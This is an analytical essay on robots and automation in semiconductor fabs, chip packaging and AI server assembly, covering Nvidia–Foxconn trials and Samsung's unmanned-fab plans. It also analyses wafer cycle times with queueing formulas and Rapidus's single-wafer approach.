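TSMC's plans for Arizona allow a rough estimate of labour's share of the cost of an advanced wafer. In April 2024, before it enlarged the project, the company expected three fabs there to cost more than $65 billion and to employ about 6,000 people directly, or 2,000 per fab. Suppose each employee costs $150,000 a year and TSMC spreads the investment over five years. Staff then cost $0.9 billion a year and the fabs $13 billion, so labour is 6 or 7 percent of their combined cost. Spreading the investment over ten years raises the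 share to about 12 percent. Including materials, electricity and spare parts would lower it, as would assuming Taiwanese wages.

That figure covers everyone, including engineers and managers. If a third of the staff were operators and robots replaced them all at no cost, the total would fall by between 2 and 4 percent. Getting 2 percent more good wafers out of the same tools would save almost 2 percent. The gains of one or two percent that Wei credits to AI in TSMC's fabs are therefore worth about as much as removing a large part of the workforce, and they don't require TSMC to buy robots.

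Idle equipment costs far more than idle people. On the five-year assumption, each Arizona fab costs about $500,000 an hour whether or not it is making chips. A maintenance robot that returned important tools to work sooner, or fitted parts so precisely that fewer restarts failed, could pay for itself even if a technician stood next to it all day. Replacing the last people who carry boxes around a new fab would hardly change the cost of a chip, and it would increase output only if tools had been waiting for those people.

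### Humanoids in old fabs

Old fabs have mostly paid off their tools, so wages make up a larger share of their costs. At some, people still move wafer containers and other materials by hand, according to EconoTimes' *Working-Level Staff at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Discuss Shared Fab Robot* (2026). Installing ceiling rails to move these materials in a building designed without them is expensive and can interrupt production.

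STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, wants to use humanoid robots instead. Its head of manufacturing, Thomas Morgenstern, showed an industry conference in Poland a video of a robot putting a wafer carrier into a tool. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Zamiast zamykać fabryki, europejski gigant wprowadza humanoidy*, Morgenstern said the robot was the company's first and spoke of having more than 100 within the next few years. They would do repetitive and physically demanding jobs, while ST retrains its workers for more specialised ones.

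Tom's Hardware points out that this is well below the automation of a modern fab, where built-in equipment does the same carrying. But ST's old plants cannot take the newest tools, and demolishing and rebuilding them would be costly and require difficult negotiations with regulators and unions. European subsidies go mainly to "first-of-a-kind" projects, so modernising an existing line often doesn't qualify. A robot that can use the existing load ports and aisles avoids most of these problems.

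Morgenstern told Reuters that one humanoid could cover three shifts out of four. If it also worked as fast as a person, 100 robots would do the work of about 300 people. Under a separate restructuring plan announced in October 2024, about 5,000 employees are to leave ST. Morgenstern said the company did not want to close any of its European sites.

Some of these robots, made by the Italian company Oversonic, are already at work. Its RoBee model started at ST's packaging and test plant in Malta in late 2025, according to כיכר השבת's *גם בתעשיית ההייטק*. Christa (2026), in *Warum ein Humanoider für die Halbleiterfertigung ein Gesicht hat*, confirms that ST uses Oversonic's humanoids and adds that they have wheels instead of legs. Wheels work well on a factory's flat floor, and their use suggests that the useful human features here are arms at the right height.

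Other machines can do similar work without looking human. The robot maker Youibot sells wheeled robots that move 300-millimetre wafer carriers through cleanrooms, some with an arm for loading tools. Youibot says it has supplied more than ten fabs, according to 이 in *코윈로보틱스, 유아이봇과 반도체 로봇 사업 확대 업무협약 체결*. ST is also spending on more ordinary automation. Evertiq's *ST invests more than €100 million in its Rousset fab* (2026) describes a project in southern France that adds 1,000 square metres of cleanroom and automates more of the production flow.

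ST's older plants mostly make chips for cars, industrial equipment and consumer devices. Humanoids may keep such plants competitive for longer, but they would add little to the supply of AI processors.

### Robots for inspection

GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, has used inspection robots for more than four years. Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, walks through the sub-fab, the floor under the cleanroom that holds the pumps and other support equipment, and collects data that can reveal a fault before a machine stops. Boston Dynamics (2026) reports that two Spots at GlobalFoundries' Singapore site have made more than 90,000 inspections since April and completed 99 percent of their missions. That is about 200 inspections per robot per day. GlobalFoundries credits Spot with preventing downtime but gives no figure for the hours saved.

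The company will also test Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid, from early 2027. According to the Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026), the partners still have to identify which manufacturing tasks a humanoid could perform in a chip factory. The Atlas test is therefore an experiment to find a use for the robot, unlike Spot, which is already working in a clear role.

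### The memory makers' plans for unmanned fabs

More output from the memory fabs of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would matter directly to the hardware loop. *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (Chen, 2026) reported in November that the three rivals were working on a shared charging standard for mobile robots in fabs, as groundwork for unmanned production. Currently, a fab that buys robots from several makers may need a different charger for each. The talks cover batteries, connectors, charging stations and battery-management software.

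The "alliance" is at an earlier stage than the word suggests. EconoTimes describes discussions among working-level staff, with no approved specification or schedule. The participants have yet to agree which parts of the charging system the standard should cover. A common charger would make it easier to add robots, particularly in older fabs, but it would not let them do any job they cannot already do.

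Samsung has the most ambitious target. The Korean newspaper ET News reported in June that the company intends to make its fabs "100 percent unmanned" by 2030 (박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 소부장 협력사와 데이터 공유 생태계 만든다*). Earlier in the year, Samsung publicly promised only to turn its plants in Korea and abroad into "AI-driven autonomous factories" by 2030. Digital Today's *Samsung Electronics to push shift to AI-driven autonomous factories by 2030* describes these as factories that actively apply AI across all manufacturing processes, which a factory could do while still employing thousands of people.

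Samsung already runs one part of the programme, a platform called DSEP through which it shares process data with suppliers in real time. 박 reports that more than 60 companies have joined, most of them toolmakers. Samsung used to keep these data to itself for security reasons, and it still shares only a limited range. The partners analyse the data together and use them in AI models meant to catch defects earlier and stabilise yield.

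DSEP could also speed up repairs. Suppliers have often had to send a technician to examine a faulty tool, because Samsung would not let confidential equipment leave the site. With live data, they can diagnose some faults remotely, according to 鉅亨網's *罷工風波後釜底抽薪？*. This saves the journey and perhaps some hours of downtime. Someone at the fab still has to do physical repairs, such as replacing a worn seal.

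Samsung set up a permanent team for fab robots on 1 September 2026. The robots are likely to start with maintenance, which contractors and the fab's own engineers do now, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. People in the industry expect something like Dextro, a robot that the toolmaker Lam Research launched in 2024 to install, fasten and clean replaceable parts. Samsung's development is at an early stage, and the team is still working out where the robots would travel and how to store parts for them. It also has to standardise the maintenance procedures before it can deploy any robots.

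TecnoAndroid's *Samsung prepara i robot per le fabbriche di chip entro il 2028* reports that Samsung wants driverless vehicles, mobile robots and robot arms in its chip plants by 2028, with help from an undisclosed outside partner. Samsung SDS plans to release software in 2027 that coordinates robots from different manufacturers and, if one breaks down, gives its job to another.

A fab is in some ways an easier place for robots than a home or a street, because the routes, machines and lighting are known in advance. Samsung could well have robots doing some maintenance by 2028. Removing everyone by 2030 would also require robots that can do rare and awkward repairs on tools from many manufacturers. The people SEMI surveyed, some of them from Samsung, expected that automating even routine maintenance would take about eight years.

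## Robots that package chips and assemble AI servers

Packaging and server assembly come after the fab. Specialised machines already do nearly all the precise handling in packaging. People still build much of a server by hand, so companies have begun testing robots with arms, cameras and learned skills in server assembly.

### Packaging machines

Nvidia's Blackwell processor combines two large processor dies with eight stacks of memory. TSMC's CoWoS technique mounts them on a shared base called an interposer. The underside of each die has thousands of solder bumps, a few hundredths of a millimetre apart. A machine called a die bonder picks up a tested die, uses cameras to line it up with marks on the interposer and sets it down so that every bump meets its contact. Heat melts the solder, joining the die to the interposer. Liquid resin then flows into the gap under the die and hardens, which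 helps keep the joints from cracking as the chip warms and cools. Other machines mould a protective layer around the dies, grind it flat, cut the interposers apart and mount each one on a substrate, a larger base that connects to the circuit board.

A general-purpose robot arm would be bad at bonding dies. A die bonder has to be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre, but a typical industrial arm returns to the same point only to within a few hundredths, about the distance from one bump to the next. The bonder is also fast, because the dies arrive in known positions and the job stays the same until the product changes.

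Small error rates are expensive in packaging because one bad joint can ruin a package full of good dies. If each placement succeeds 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, about 90 percent of packages (0.99¹⁰) will have all ten dies and stacks placed correctly. To lose only one package in a thousand, the machine has to place 99.99 percent of the parts correctly. Robots that assemble servers have the same problem with compounding errors.

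Packaging plants have also automated much of the transport between machines, as fabs did earlier. ASE, the largest packaging contractor, describes some of its factories in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, as lights-out, and TSMC describes its packaging plant in Zhunan as highly automated. As in fabs, technicians still have to repair the machines. More dexterous robots would not have helped much when CoWoS capacity limited the supply of AI processors in 2023 and 2024, a shortage TSMC addressed by adding machines and plants.

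### What people do on a server line

Machines have also mounted the small components on circuit boards for decades. Manual work begins when a finished board goes into a tray, a flat metal case that holds one computer and its power supply, cooling and cables. The trays then slide into a rack. Most of the robot trials so far have involved Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which Nvidia says combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. At four GPUs per tray, that makes 18 compute trays, and other trays hold the switches that connect them.

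Instrumental's *NVIDIA Case Study* calls the assembly of these systems "largely manual". Instrumental sells software for finding manufacturing faults, so it benefits when assembly is difficult, but Nvidia's own accounts are similar. Nvidia's *How Dell Technologies Is Building the Engines of AI Factories* describes employees at a Dell plant sliding trays into GB200 racks, the generation before GB300, then testing the systems. Each rack has 1.2 million parts, though most are presumably tiny components that machines had already soldered to the boards.

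Cabling is the hardest part of the job. In Fast Company's *Where Nvidia is going, it doesn’t need cables*, Nvidia's head of hardware engineering, Andrew Bell, says a GB200 or GB300 tray has 50 or 60 cables and takes two to three hours to assemble. When production started, workers had about a 20 percent chance of getting a tray right the first time. That rate rose with practice, but Nvidia ships the parts to many manufacturing partners, and each new team had to learn the job again.

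A robot that assembles trays is worth buying if it makes fewer mistakes than people do, or if it lets a new factory reach full output without first training hundreds of workers. Saving wages is a lesser reason. Assembling a GB300 rack's 18 trays takes 54 hours at three hours each, or $2,700 in wages at an assumed $50 an hour. In Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth*, Huang puts the newer Vera Rubin rack at $4 million. Even if a GB300 rack cost half that, tray assembly would account for less than 0.2 percent of the cost.

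### The GB300 trial

In October 2026, Nvidia published results from a trial with Foxconn in which robots did two of the more awkward jobs in building GB300 trays. Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026) reports the companies' summary that robots had improved the success rates of critical steps. The detailed figures show that the robots are still far from ordinary production.

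According to ServerNews, the trial focused on test trays, which Nvidia uses to check that its systems work before shipping them to customers. Nvidia makes relatively few of these trays and often changes the design, so a conventional automated line, with fixtures that hold every part in an exact position, would hardly pay for itself before the next change. The trial therefore used robots that could adapt to some variation in the parts and their positions.

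One job was to fit a busbar, a metal bar that distributes electric power. The robot had to grip the bar, carry it to the tray, seat it and screw it down at 16 points. If the bar sits slightly crooked, the screws may not go in.

The other job was to plug in four cable connectors, two large and two small. The sockets on the server board leave very little room for error. The cables also bend differently each time and tug on the plugs, so the robot can't simply repeat a recorded movement.

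World Journal's *Nvidia攜鴻海攻AI 機器人幫大忙 伺服器產線自動化首曝光* describes the equipment, which Nvidia's robotics laboratory in Seattle and its Isaac engineering team developed with Foxconn. The robots have precise force sensors and 3D-printed fingers that adapt to the part they are holding. A separate vision model estimates each connector's pose, which consists of three numbers for location and three for rotation. The robot needs all six to bring a plug to its socket at the right angle. Nvidia developed the model to pick out small connectors amid reflections from bare metal, which can confuse an ordinary vision system.

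Force sensing helps with the errors that remain. If a plug is half a millimetre off, it will hit the rim of the socket, and the sensor will register resistance earlier than expected. The robot can then stop, back off and try again slightly to one side. Without the sensor, it might keep pushing and bend the pins.

ServerNews gives these results and targets:

| Job | Success rate | Target | Time | Target time |
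|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the busbar | over 95% | 99.5% | 160 s | 124 s |
| Plugging in four connectors | 90–95% | — | about 160 s (40 s each) | 72 s |

One robot station doing the jobs one after the other takes about 320 seconds, against a target of 196. UDN's *輝達分享與鴻海最新自動化成果 機器人組裝GB300成功率突破95%* adds that the robots' cycle time is no more than twice that of a skilled worker, though it is unclear whether this is a result or a target. Slow robots are easier to use than unreliable ones, since a robot that takes twice as long as a person can match that person's output by working two shifts.

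If the 16 screws were the only source of failure, a 95 percent success rate for the whole busbar job would mean that the robot got 99.7 percent of the screws right. But Nvidia's target allows one failed busbar in 200, and the robots fail on up to one in 20, so they need to fail about a tenth as often.

A tray passes only if both jobs succeed. If failures are independent, the chance of this is the product of the separate success rates. The 90 to 95 percent for connectors could apply to all four together or to each one. If it applies to all four together, and the busbar succeeds 95 percent of the time, the share of trays that pass lies between

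0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86 and 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90

If it applies to each connector, the share lies between

0.95 × 0.90⁴ = 0.62 and 0.95 × 0.95⁴ = 0.77

A factory making 1,000 trays a day would therefore have to repair or finish about 100 to 380 of them by hand, or about two to seven in each 18-tray rack. Those figures cover only two of the jobs in building a tray. If a robot did all the cabling, with perhaps 100 plugs per tray and a 99.5 percent success rate on each, only about 61 percent of trays would have every plug inserted correctly.

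Treating connector failures as independent is a simplification. A badly adjusted camera could spoil all four connectors on one tray, and when failures cluster like this, the same number of failures affects fewer trays. A failed tray may still be usable, because a worker can push a plug fully in within seconds if the robot reports the problem. The dangerous failures are the ones the robot doesn't detect, such as a plug that seems to be in but comes loose when the rack is moved.

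Nvidia accepts that the system is not ready for mass use. ServerNews reports that one remaining problem is coordinating the robot arms while they plug in the connectors. Robots that leave at least a tenth of trays unfinished could not improve yields or make deliveries smoother, although World Journal credits them with both and describes the trial as work on the production lines for GB300 and Vera Rubin. The trial does show that learned robot skills now work most of the time on jobs that older automation could not do at all.

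### Teaching robots a new server every year

Nvidia now releases a new design every year, so a robot that takes nine months to set up would do only a few months of useful work before the design changed. Skild AI, an American start-up, says the assembly of Blackwell systems changes with every product cycle, which used to require reprogramming every robot on the line. It sells the Skild Brain, a general model that was trained on videos of people and in simulation and can control many kinds of robot.

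Skild AI's *The Reindustrial Revolution* (March 2026) describes two robot arms doing what appears to be the same busbar job as in Nvidia's trial. They place the busbar, add a block that holds it in position, drive 16 screws and remove the block. People were doing this work at a Foxconn factory at the time. A single neural network controls the whole sequence, after extra training on a small amount of data for the task. The network also corrects the position of the screwdriver when something moves, which is hard to program by hand because an engineer would have to foresee each disturbance. Skild AI published a video of the job but no success rate.

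It is unclear how widely Foxconn uses the system. The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines*, a Reuters report from the same month, says Skild's model will power robots on Foxconn's Houston lines, in what the companies called an early commercial deployment. The Next Web (2026) reported in August that the model was already running there. Nvidia is more cautious in its post on Skild's newer S1 model, saying the companies "are deploying" it, which could mean anything from a trial to full production.

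S1 can attempt a new task after seeing one video of a person doing it, with no further training. In a test with a potted plant, Skild's team took 11 minutes to go from recording the video to having a robot do the job. S1 completed about 66 percent of the steps in new multi-step tasks, compared with 9 percent for a similar system. At that rate, it would complete a five-step job only about 13 percent of the time (0.66⁵) if the steps were independent. For now, a robot on a server line needs training on the particular job.

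To prepare that training, engineers have to spend time collecting data, running tests, putting the parts back after every attempt and adjusting the software. In *ENPIRE*, researchers from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley gave most of this work to coding agents (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026). One of their test tasks was to plug a GPU into a motherboard.

To set up the task, a person records a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and specifies how accurately the system must tell them apart. The agents then write software that keeps the robot within safe limits, uses camera images and sensor readings to determine whether each attempt succeeded, and resets everything for the next one. In the GPU task, the robot has to find the slot, pull the GPU out without letting it slip, and return it to its starting position so that a person doesn't have to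 unplug it after every success.

In the second stage the agents work without people. They read research papers, change the training code, try the result on the robot and study the logs and videos. They can write fixed rules for the robot, train it to imitate demonstrations or use reinforcement learning. Up to eight two-armed robots run in parallel, each with its own agent, and the agents copy useful changes from one another. Learning to insert pins into 4-millimetre holes almost perfectly took more than an hour and a half with one robot and about 40 minutes with eight. With eight robots, the agents spent more time reading each other's work, which left the robots idle for longer, and their token use rose much faster than the learning time fell.

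The paper's 99 percent success rate applies to three other tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into place, putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. For GPU insertion, Xiao and colleagues report only a "high success rate", which the agents reached after receiving notes from their work on the pins. The measure is also generous because it allows the robot eight retries. If eight attempts were independent, a robot with only a 44 percent chance of success on each would still complete the task 99 percent of the time. The researchers point out that the attempts are not independent, since the robot can react to the previous failure, and that recovering from mistakes is itself a useful skill. On an assembly line, though, every retry takes time and may damage the part.

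A reader commenting on Tyson's *Nvidia reveals AI robots that taught themselves to install GPUs into motherboards* objected that an ordinary line with fixtures and preprogrammed robots would have inserted hundreds of thousands of GPUs in the time this robot took to learn. That is probably right for a product that stays the same for years, but it is less convincing for Nvidia's test trays, where the time spent designing fixtures makes that kind of automation impractical.

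AI agents can do much of the engineering needed to teach a robot a precise insertion, and can do it in hours. This result matters more for AI servers than the GPU task does, because the GPUs in a GB300 tray come soldered to their board. If the method works as well on cabled connectors, Foxconn could retrain its robots for each new server without a large team of robotics engineers. Xiao and colleagues did not test cabled connectors, and the best result in a laboratory is weak evidence of how a robot would perform over 10,000 trays.

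### Foxconn's humanoids in Houston

In October 2025, Foxconn announced that it would also use humanoid robots at its plant in Houston, Texas, which makes AI servers for Nvidia. Lee reported for Reuters that the companies had earlier aimed to do this in the first quarter of 2026.

A Foxconn engineer said the company would start slightly later, in mid-April, with "fewer than 10" humanoids on a GB300 line (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026, *Foxconn’s Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says*). Like the ones at STMicroelectronics, they have wheels instead of legs. At a trade show in March, they moved parts, fastened screws and handled materials, all structured and repetitive tasks. The engineer had no timeline for harder work.

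By 30 October, Foxconn had "more than 10" humanoid robots in Texas, the head of its industrial internet unit told Reuters (*Foxconn working on new tie-up with OpenAI, says no AI bubble*, 2026). They are spread across its facilities there, which include six factory buildings in Houston. The unit introduced two more wheeled models that month. One lifts things vertically, and the other bends at the waist to assemble, load and unload. Foxconn also plans to use humanoids outside Texas, in Wisconsin and California according to ServerNews.

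About ten robots can't have much effect on output at a company that holds more than 40 percent of the world market for AI servers. In August, Foxconn told investors that it expected its shipments of AI racks to more than double this year, and nearly all of that growth must have come from people and conventional machines. At this stage, the humanoids are probably most useful for the data they provide. Leo Guo, a Foxconn manager, said at the same trade show that after a robot is in the factory, the company still has to collect data to improve it. A sales director at Solomon, another automation company, estimated that humanoids would need about three years to become fully functional in real workplaces.

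A humanoid also has fewer advantages in a server factory than in an old fab. ST cannot easily rebuild its plants around new machines, while Foxconn is setting up new lines, and Nvidia can still change the design of the products made on them. Foxconn is pursuing other kinds of robot too. Dawn's *Taiwan's Foxconn expands AI push with OpenAI deal* reports an agreement with Intrinsic, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, to develop and deploy robots in Foxconn's American plants.

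### Taking out the cables

Nvidia has had more success by changing the product than by improving the robots. This approach, called design for assembly, means choosing parts and connections that are easy to put together. The Vera Rubin tray has two cables, one for power and one for the network, while its predecessor had 50 or 60.

The change started with cooling. Bell told Fast Company that Nvidia found a way to cool the whole tray with liquid and remove the fans. That left room for a midplane, a rigid board across the middle of the tray that the other parts plug into directly. In the older tray, a midplane would have blocked the air from the fans. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis also describes the new design as more modular, which is meant to make integration faster and more efficient.

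Bell said a Vera Rubin tray takes five minutes to assemble instead of two to three hours, and has a 95 percent chance of being assembled correctly the first time, even in a factory that has never built one. He expected that chance to rise to 98 or 99 percent after a month.

Simple arithmetic suggests that most of the improvement comes from having fewer steps. Each cable has two ends, so the old tray had 100 to 120 connections to make, say 110. If connection errors were the only reason trays failed, a 20 percent success rate would imply that workers made each connection correctly with probability

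0.20^(1/110) ≈ 0.985

The new tray's two cables have four ends. At the same reliability per connection, the chance of getting all four right is

0.985⁴ ≈ 0.94

This almost exactly matches Bell's figure for the new tray, even though the calculation assumes no improvement in anyone's skill. Removing 106 chances to make a mistake is still a very effective way to reduce errors, though the real causes of failure are surely more varied and the calculation ignores the new tray's midplane connections.

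Rigid parts are also much easier for robots to handle than cables. A module that slides straight into a midplane follows nearly the same path each time, so conventional arms with fixtures can install it. While Nvidia's trial robots were learning to plug in cables, the company was removing most of them from its next product. The skill won't become useless right away, because Foxconn expects demand for the older GB systems to last at least into 2027, and other equipment still has cables.

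### How much of the line is automatic

UDN's *輝達Vera Rubin NVL72量產機櫃亮相 鴻海組裝、出貨微軟100%自動生產* says in its headline and opening that a 100 percent automated production line made the first production Vera Rubin rack, which Foxconn's subsidiary Ingrasys built for Microsoft. World Journal repeats the claim.

In the same UDN article, Nvidia says only that the assembly of each *compute tray* is 100 percent automated, with robot arms completing one tray a minute. A Vera Rubin rack has 18 compute trays, plus nine switch trays, a frame, power equipment, cooling pipes and the connections between them. People or machines must also install the trays and test the finished rack. Nvidia's statement does not cover these other parts and steps, so it does not support the claim that robots build the entire rack.

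Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, likewise said that the company can make one Vera Rubin server tray every minute without human intervention, according to Taiwan News. According to the same article, Huang said that the time to assemble a rack has fallen from two hours to five minutes. Bell gives almost the same figures for a tray, which is much more plausible because a rack contains 18 trays.

A line with five stations that each do one minute of work can finish a tray every minute, even though each tray spends five minutes on the line. In the same way, the hardware cycle can be longer than the interval between releases.

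Both the automation figure and the speed come from companies that sell the product. Even if both are accurate, people probably still supply the line with parts and deal with faults. At 60 trays an hour, a 95 percent success rate would leave three trays an hour that need another look. A 99 percent rate would leave about one every 100 minutes, which a small crew could easily manage.

A line that kept up this pace around the clock would make 1,440 compute trays a day, enough for 80 racks worth $320 million at $4 million each. A few such lines could assemble a large part of Nvidia's output, so a shortage of processors or memory would probably limit the supply of Vera Rubin systems before tray assembly did.

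Testing and repair may now take more time than assembly. Instrumental and Nvidia use AI to find the causes of faults while systems are being built and checked, and Instrumental reports that this has sped up final system builds by up to 14 days. Nvidia says that software from DeepHow tracks workers' movements as they assemble GB300 boards at Foxconn and helps raise the share of boards built correctly the first time by 3 percent. Taiwan News reports that Wistron generates artificial images of defects to train its inspection systems, which improved detection by 5 to 20 percent.

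These figures also come from vendors and their customers, and none involves a robot arm. But a tray that takes five minutes to build can still spend days in testing if it has a bad connection that no one can find.

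## How much automation could shorten the hardware cycle

A robotic line can assemble a server tray in minutes, but its processors come from wafers that spend months in a fab. Machines already carry and process those wafers, so faster robots alone would save little time. The wafers spend much of those months waiting, and how long they wait depends on how busy the tools are, how irregularly work reaches them, and how many wafers travel together.

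### Where the months go

*Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) divides wafer cycle time, the time from a wafer's first step to its last, into processing, waiting and transport. A wafer returns to the same machines for each of its dozens of layers, so all three add up over hundreds of steps. *Flow Shop Scheduling with Stochastic Reentry* (2026) analyses this pattern of repeated returns.

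*Simulation Analysis of Semiconductor Manufacturing with Small Lot Size* (Schmidt and Rose, 2008) simulates a typical fab making a chip with 23 patterned layers. The chip needed 209 processing steps, plus 165 measurement steps that most wafers skipped. Making it took about 18 days, or 0.78 days per layer. Schmidt and Rose say that real fabs could hardly match this, partly because their model never puts wafers on hold.

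Newer chips have many more layers. A slide by Ishimaru shows the number of layers that need EUV lithography increasing by a factor of six and a half between the 7-nanometre and 3-nanometre generations. If a chip has 80 layers in all and each takes a day and a half, its wafers take 120 days to process.

Even at a tool, a wafer spends most of its time waiting. If an etching tool processes a carrier's 25 wafers one at a time, at two minutes each, the carrier stays for 50 minutes and each wafer spends 48 of them waiting in it. A furnace heats all its wafers at once, but the first carriers to arrive may have to wait for others to fill it. At STMicroelectronics, Bonnin, Mercier and colleagues (2003) named this as one of the main causes of long cycle times in *Single-wafer/mini-batch approach for fast cycle time in advanced 300-mm fab*.

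### Faster wafers are not more wafers

Little's law, which J. D. C. Little published in 1961, connects the speed of a factory to the amount of unfinished work inside it:

wafers in progress = output rate × wafer cycle time

*FabTime Wafer Fab Cycle Time Tutorial and Queueing Formula Examples* (Chance and Robinson, 2000) gives the example of a fab that can finish 500 wafers a week. With 1,000 wafers inside, each takes two weeks. With 1,500, each takes three weeks, and the fab still finishes 500 a week.

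By the same law, shortening the cycle time at a fixed output reduces the number of wafers in progress. The Japanese manufacturer Rapidus plans to make 25,000 wafers a month. With a cycle time of 120 days, it would have about 100,000 wafers in progress. With 50 days, it would have about 42,000 and still make 25,000 a month. The faster fab would deliver its first wafers 70 days sooner, giving it a constant lead of about 58,000 wafers in total output.

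A shorter cycle mainly helps a company that is waiting to find out whether a new design works. A company that already has a good chip and can't get enough of it needs more tools or better yield. Shorter cycles therefore speed up the chip technology loop, in which each chip does more, but do much less for the chip production loop, in which fabs multiply.

### Why busy tools have long queues

Chance and Robinson give an example of how queues form. If a tool takes 15 minutes per carrier and carriers arrive exactly 15 minutes apart, no carrier waits and the tool is never idle. If the previous step is instead a furnace that releases four carriers together every hour, the tool has the same amount of work, but the carriers wait 0, 15, 30 and 45 minutes, an average of 22.5.

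Irregular arrivals do more damage when a tool has little spare time to catch up. The standard approximation, Kingman's formula, is

waiting time ≈ V × u/(1 − u) × processing time

Here u is the tool's utilisation, the share of its available time that it spends working. V measures how irregular arrivals and processing times are. It is 0 if both are perfectly regular and 1 if both are completely random, like calls to a telephone exchange.

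For the random case, the factor u/(1 − u) follows from Little's law. Let L be the average number of carriers at the tool, including the one it is working on, and let t be the average processing time. A new carrier has to wait for the L carriers ahead of it, which takes L × t, and then needs t for itself. Carriers arrive at a rate of u/t, so Little's law gives

L = (u/t) × (L + 1) × t = u × (L + 1)

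and therefore L = u/(1 − u). For a one-hour step with V = 1, the waits are as follows:

| Utilisation | u/(1 − u) | Average wait | Total time at the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 80% | 4 | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| 90% | 9 | 9 hours | 10 hours |
| 95% | 19 | 19 hours | 20 hours |

Lowering tool utilization from 90 to 80 percent cuts the factor from 9 to 4 and halves the total time, with no new technology. But the fab then needs 12.5 percent more tools for the same output. If tools account for three-quarters of the cost of a $22 billion fab, the extra ones cost about $2 billion. TSMC planned to spend roughly $22 billion on each of its first three fabs in Arizona. Without extra tools, the fab would make 11 percent fewer chips. When customers are buying every AI processor they can get, few manufacturers would accept either the added cost or the lost output.

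Chance and Robinson say that planners typically leave about 15 percent idle time on each group of tools, because waits grow rapidly when there is less. Real waits are shorter than those in the table, since a fab has several tools of most kinds and a carrier can go to whichever is free first. Schelasin (2011) estimated the wait at each step from a fab's past data, starting from a version of Kingman's formula for groups of machines. In Schmidt and Rose's simulation, total cycle time was only 1.75 times processing time, even with the fab at 92.5 percent of capacity.

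Automation can reduce V. Late deliveries, breakdowns and carriers left on a tool after processing all make the flow less regular. Chance and Robinson compare factories that must keep cycle time within three times processing time. The most regular one can run at about 80 percent of its theoretical capacity, and the least regular at only 45 percent. A fab that became more regular could therefore choose to finish wafers sooner or produce more of them. Robots that shorten repairs, or software that predicts when repairs will be needed, would therefore help even if they didn't move wafers.

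Better scheduling also helps, though perhaps least in the fabs that make AI chips. Chance and Robinson simulated a fab under two rules: start a furnace with whatever wafers are waiting, or always wait for a full load. In a nearly empty fab, waiting for full loads made the average cycle time almost 70 percent longer. In a very busy fab, the two rules gave practically the same result because there were always enough wafers to fill the furnace.

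### Processing wafers one at a time

Rapidus wants to eliminate batches. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the company says it will make 2-nanometre wafers in 50 days, compared with a typical 120, and urgent ones in 15. The company's figure for the typical time has varied, and in January 2024 Ishimaru put it at nearly six months.

Large chipmakers already process wafers one at a time for the most delicate steps, such as lithography and plasma etching. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* says that Intel, Samsung and TSMC process wafers in batches for other steps, including oxidation, cleaning and annealing (heating the wafer to repair or alter the silicon). Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time at every step. Wafers would no longer wait for a furnace to fill, and furnaces would no longer send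 several carriers of wafers to the next queue at once.

Fabs process wafers in batches because it is cheaper. A furnace that holds eight carriers of 25 wafers and runs for 12 hours averages 3.6 minutes per wafer. To match that rate, a single-wafer tool has to process each wafer in 3.6 minutes, or the fab has to buy several tools. Schmidt and Rose found that single-wafer tools existed for most of these batch steps in 2008, but that fabs didn't use them because they cost more to own and run.

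Rapidus's plan draws on a simulation published long before the company was founded. Ishimaru's slides show the results, which come from *A new fab concept in the 300 mm wafer era* (Koike, 2000). Atsuyoshi Koike, who now runs Rapidus, wrote the paper while at Trecenti, a Japanese manufacturer that built an early fab with only single-wafer tools. He simulated a fab with the ordinary mix of batch and single-wafer tools, one with only single-wafer tools, and one that also cut the number of wafers per carrier from 25 to 13. Smaller lots (groups of wafers that travel together) save time because each wafer waits for fewer others at every tool.

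Schmidt and Rose tested almost the same changes, with lots of 24 and 12 wafers. They found smaller gains:

| Change | Koike's cut in cycle time | Schmidt and Rose's cut | 120 days would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-wafer tools only | 40% | 24% | 72 or 91 days |
| Single-wafer tools and half-size lots | 60% | about 42% | 48 or 69 days |

The 50-day target is close to Koike's best case and may well come from it. In Schmidt and Rose's model, a fab would have to use two-wafer lots to reach 50 days, and they thought lots that small added too little benefit to justify the difficulty of handling them. But the fab in their main model makes only one product. They expected single-wafer tools to save more in a fab with many products, which can't always share a furnace, and Rapidus intends to serve many small customers.

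Trecenti also provides a precedent. Semiconductor Digest's *Is total single wafer the fundamental change the industry needs?* reports that Trecenti normally took one day per patterned layer but once finished a 25-layer chip in 5.8 days, or 0.23 days per layer. If Rapidus's chips have 80 layers, 50 days works out to about 0.63 days per layer, which is faster than Trecenti's normal pace but much slower than its record. The 15-day target works out to 0.19 days per layer, which would beat the record on a far more complicated chip.

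The 15 days apply only to hot lots, which go to the front of every queue and delay the lots they overtake. FabTime (2023), which sells fab-management software, gives an example in which two hot lots reached a group of lithography machines within an hour. About 25 lots were waiting, and the hot lots delayed them by roughly 0.8 and 0.5 hours. A fab can do this for a few customers but not for all of them. Other fabs also run hot lots, so the fair comparison for Rapidus's 15 days is with their hot lots, not the ordinary 120 days.

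### What the robots contribute

Rapidus also moves wafers on a ceiling-mounted grid, where each load can take its own path, instead of on rails laid out as a raceway, according to Futurum. Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* (2025) says the idea comes from warehouse automation and is meant to reduce bottlenecks in wafer handling. On a grid, a vehicle can go around a stopped one.

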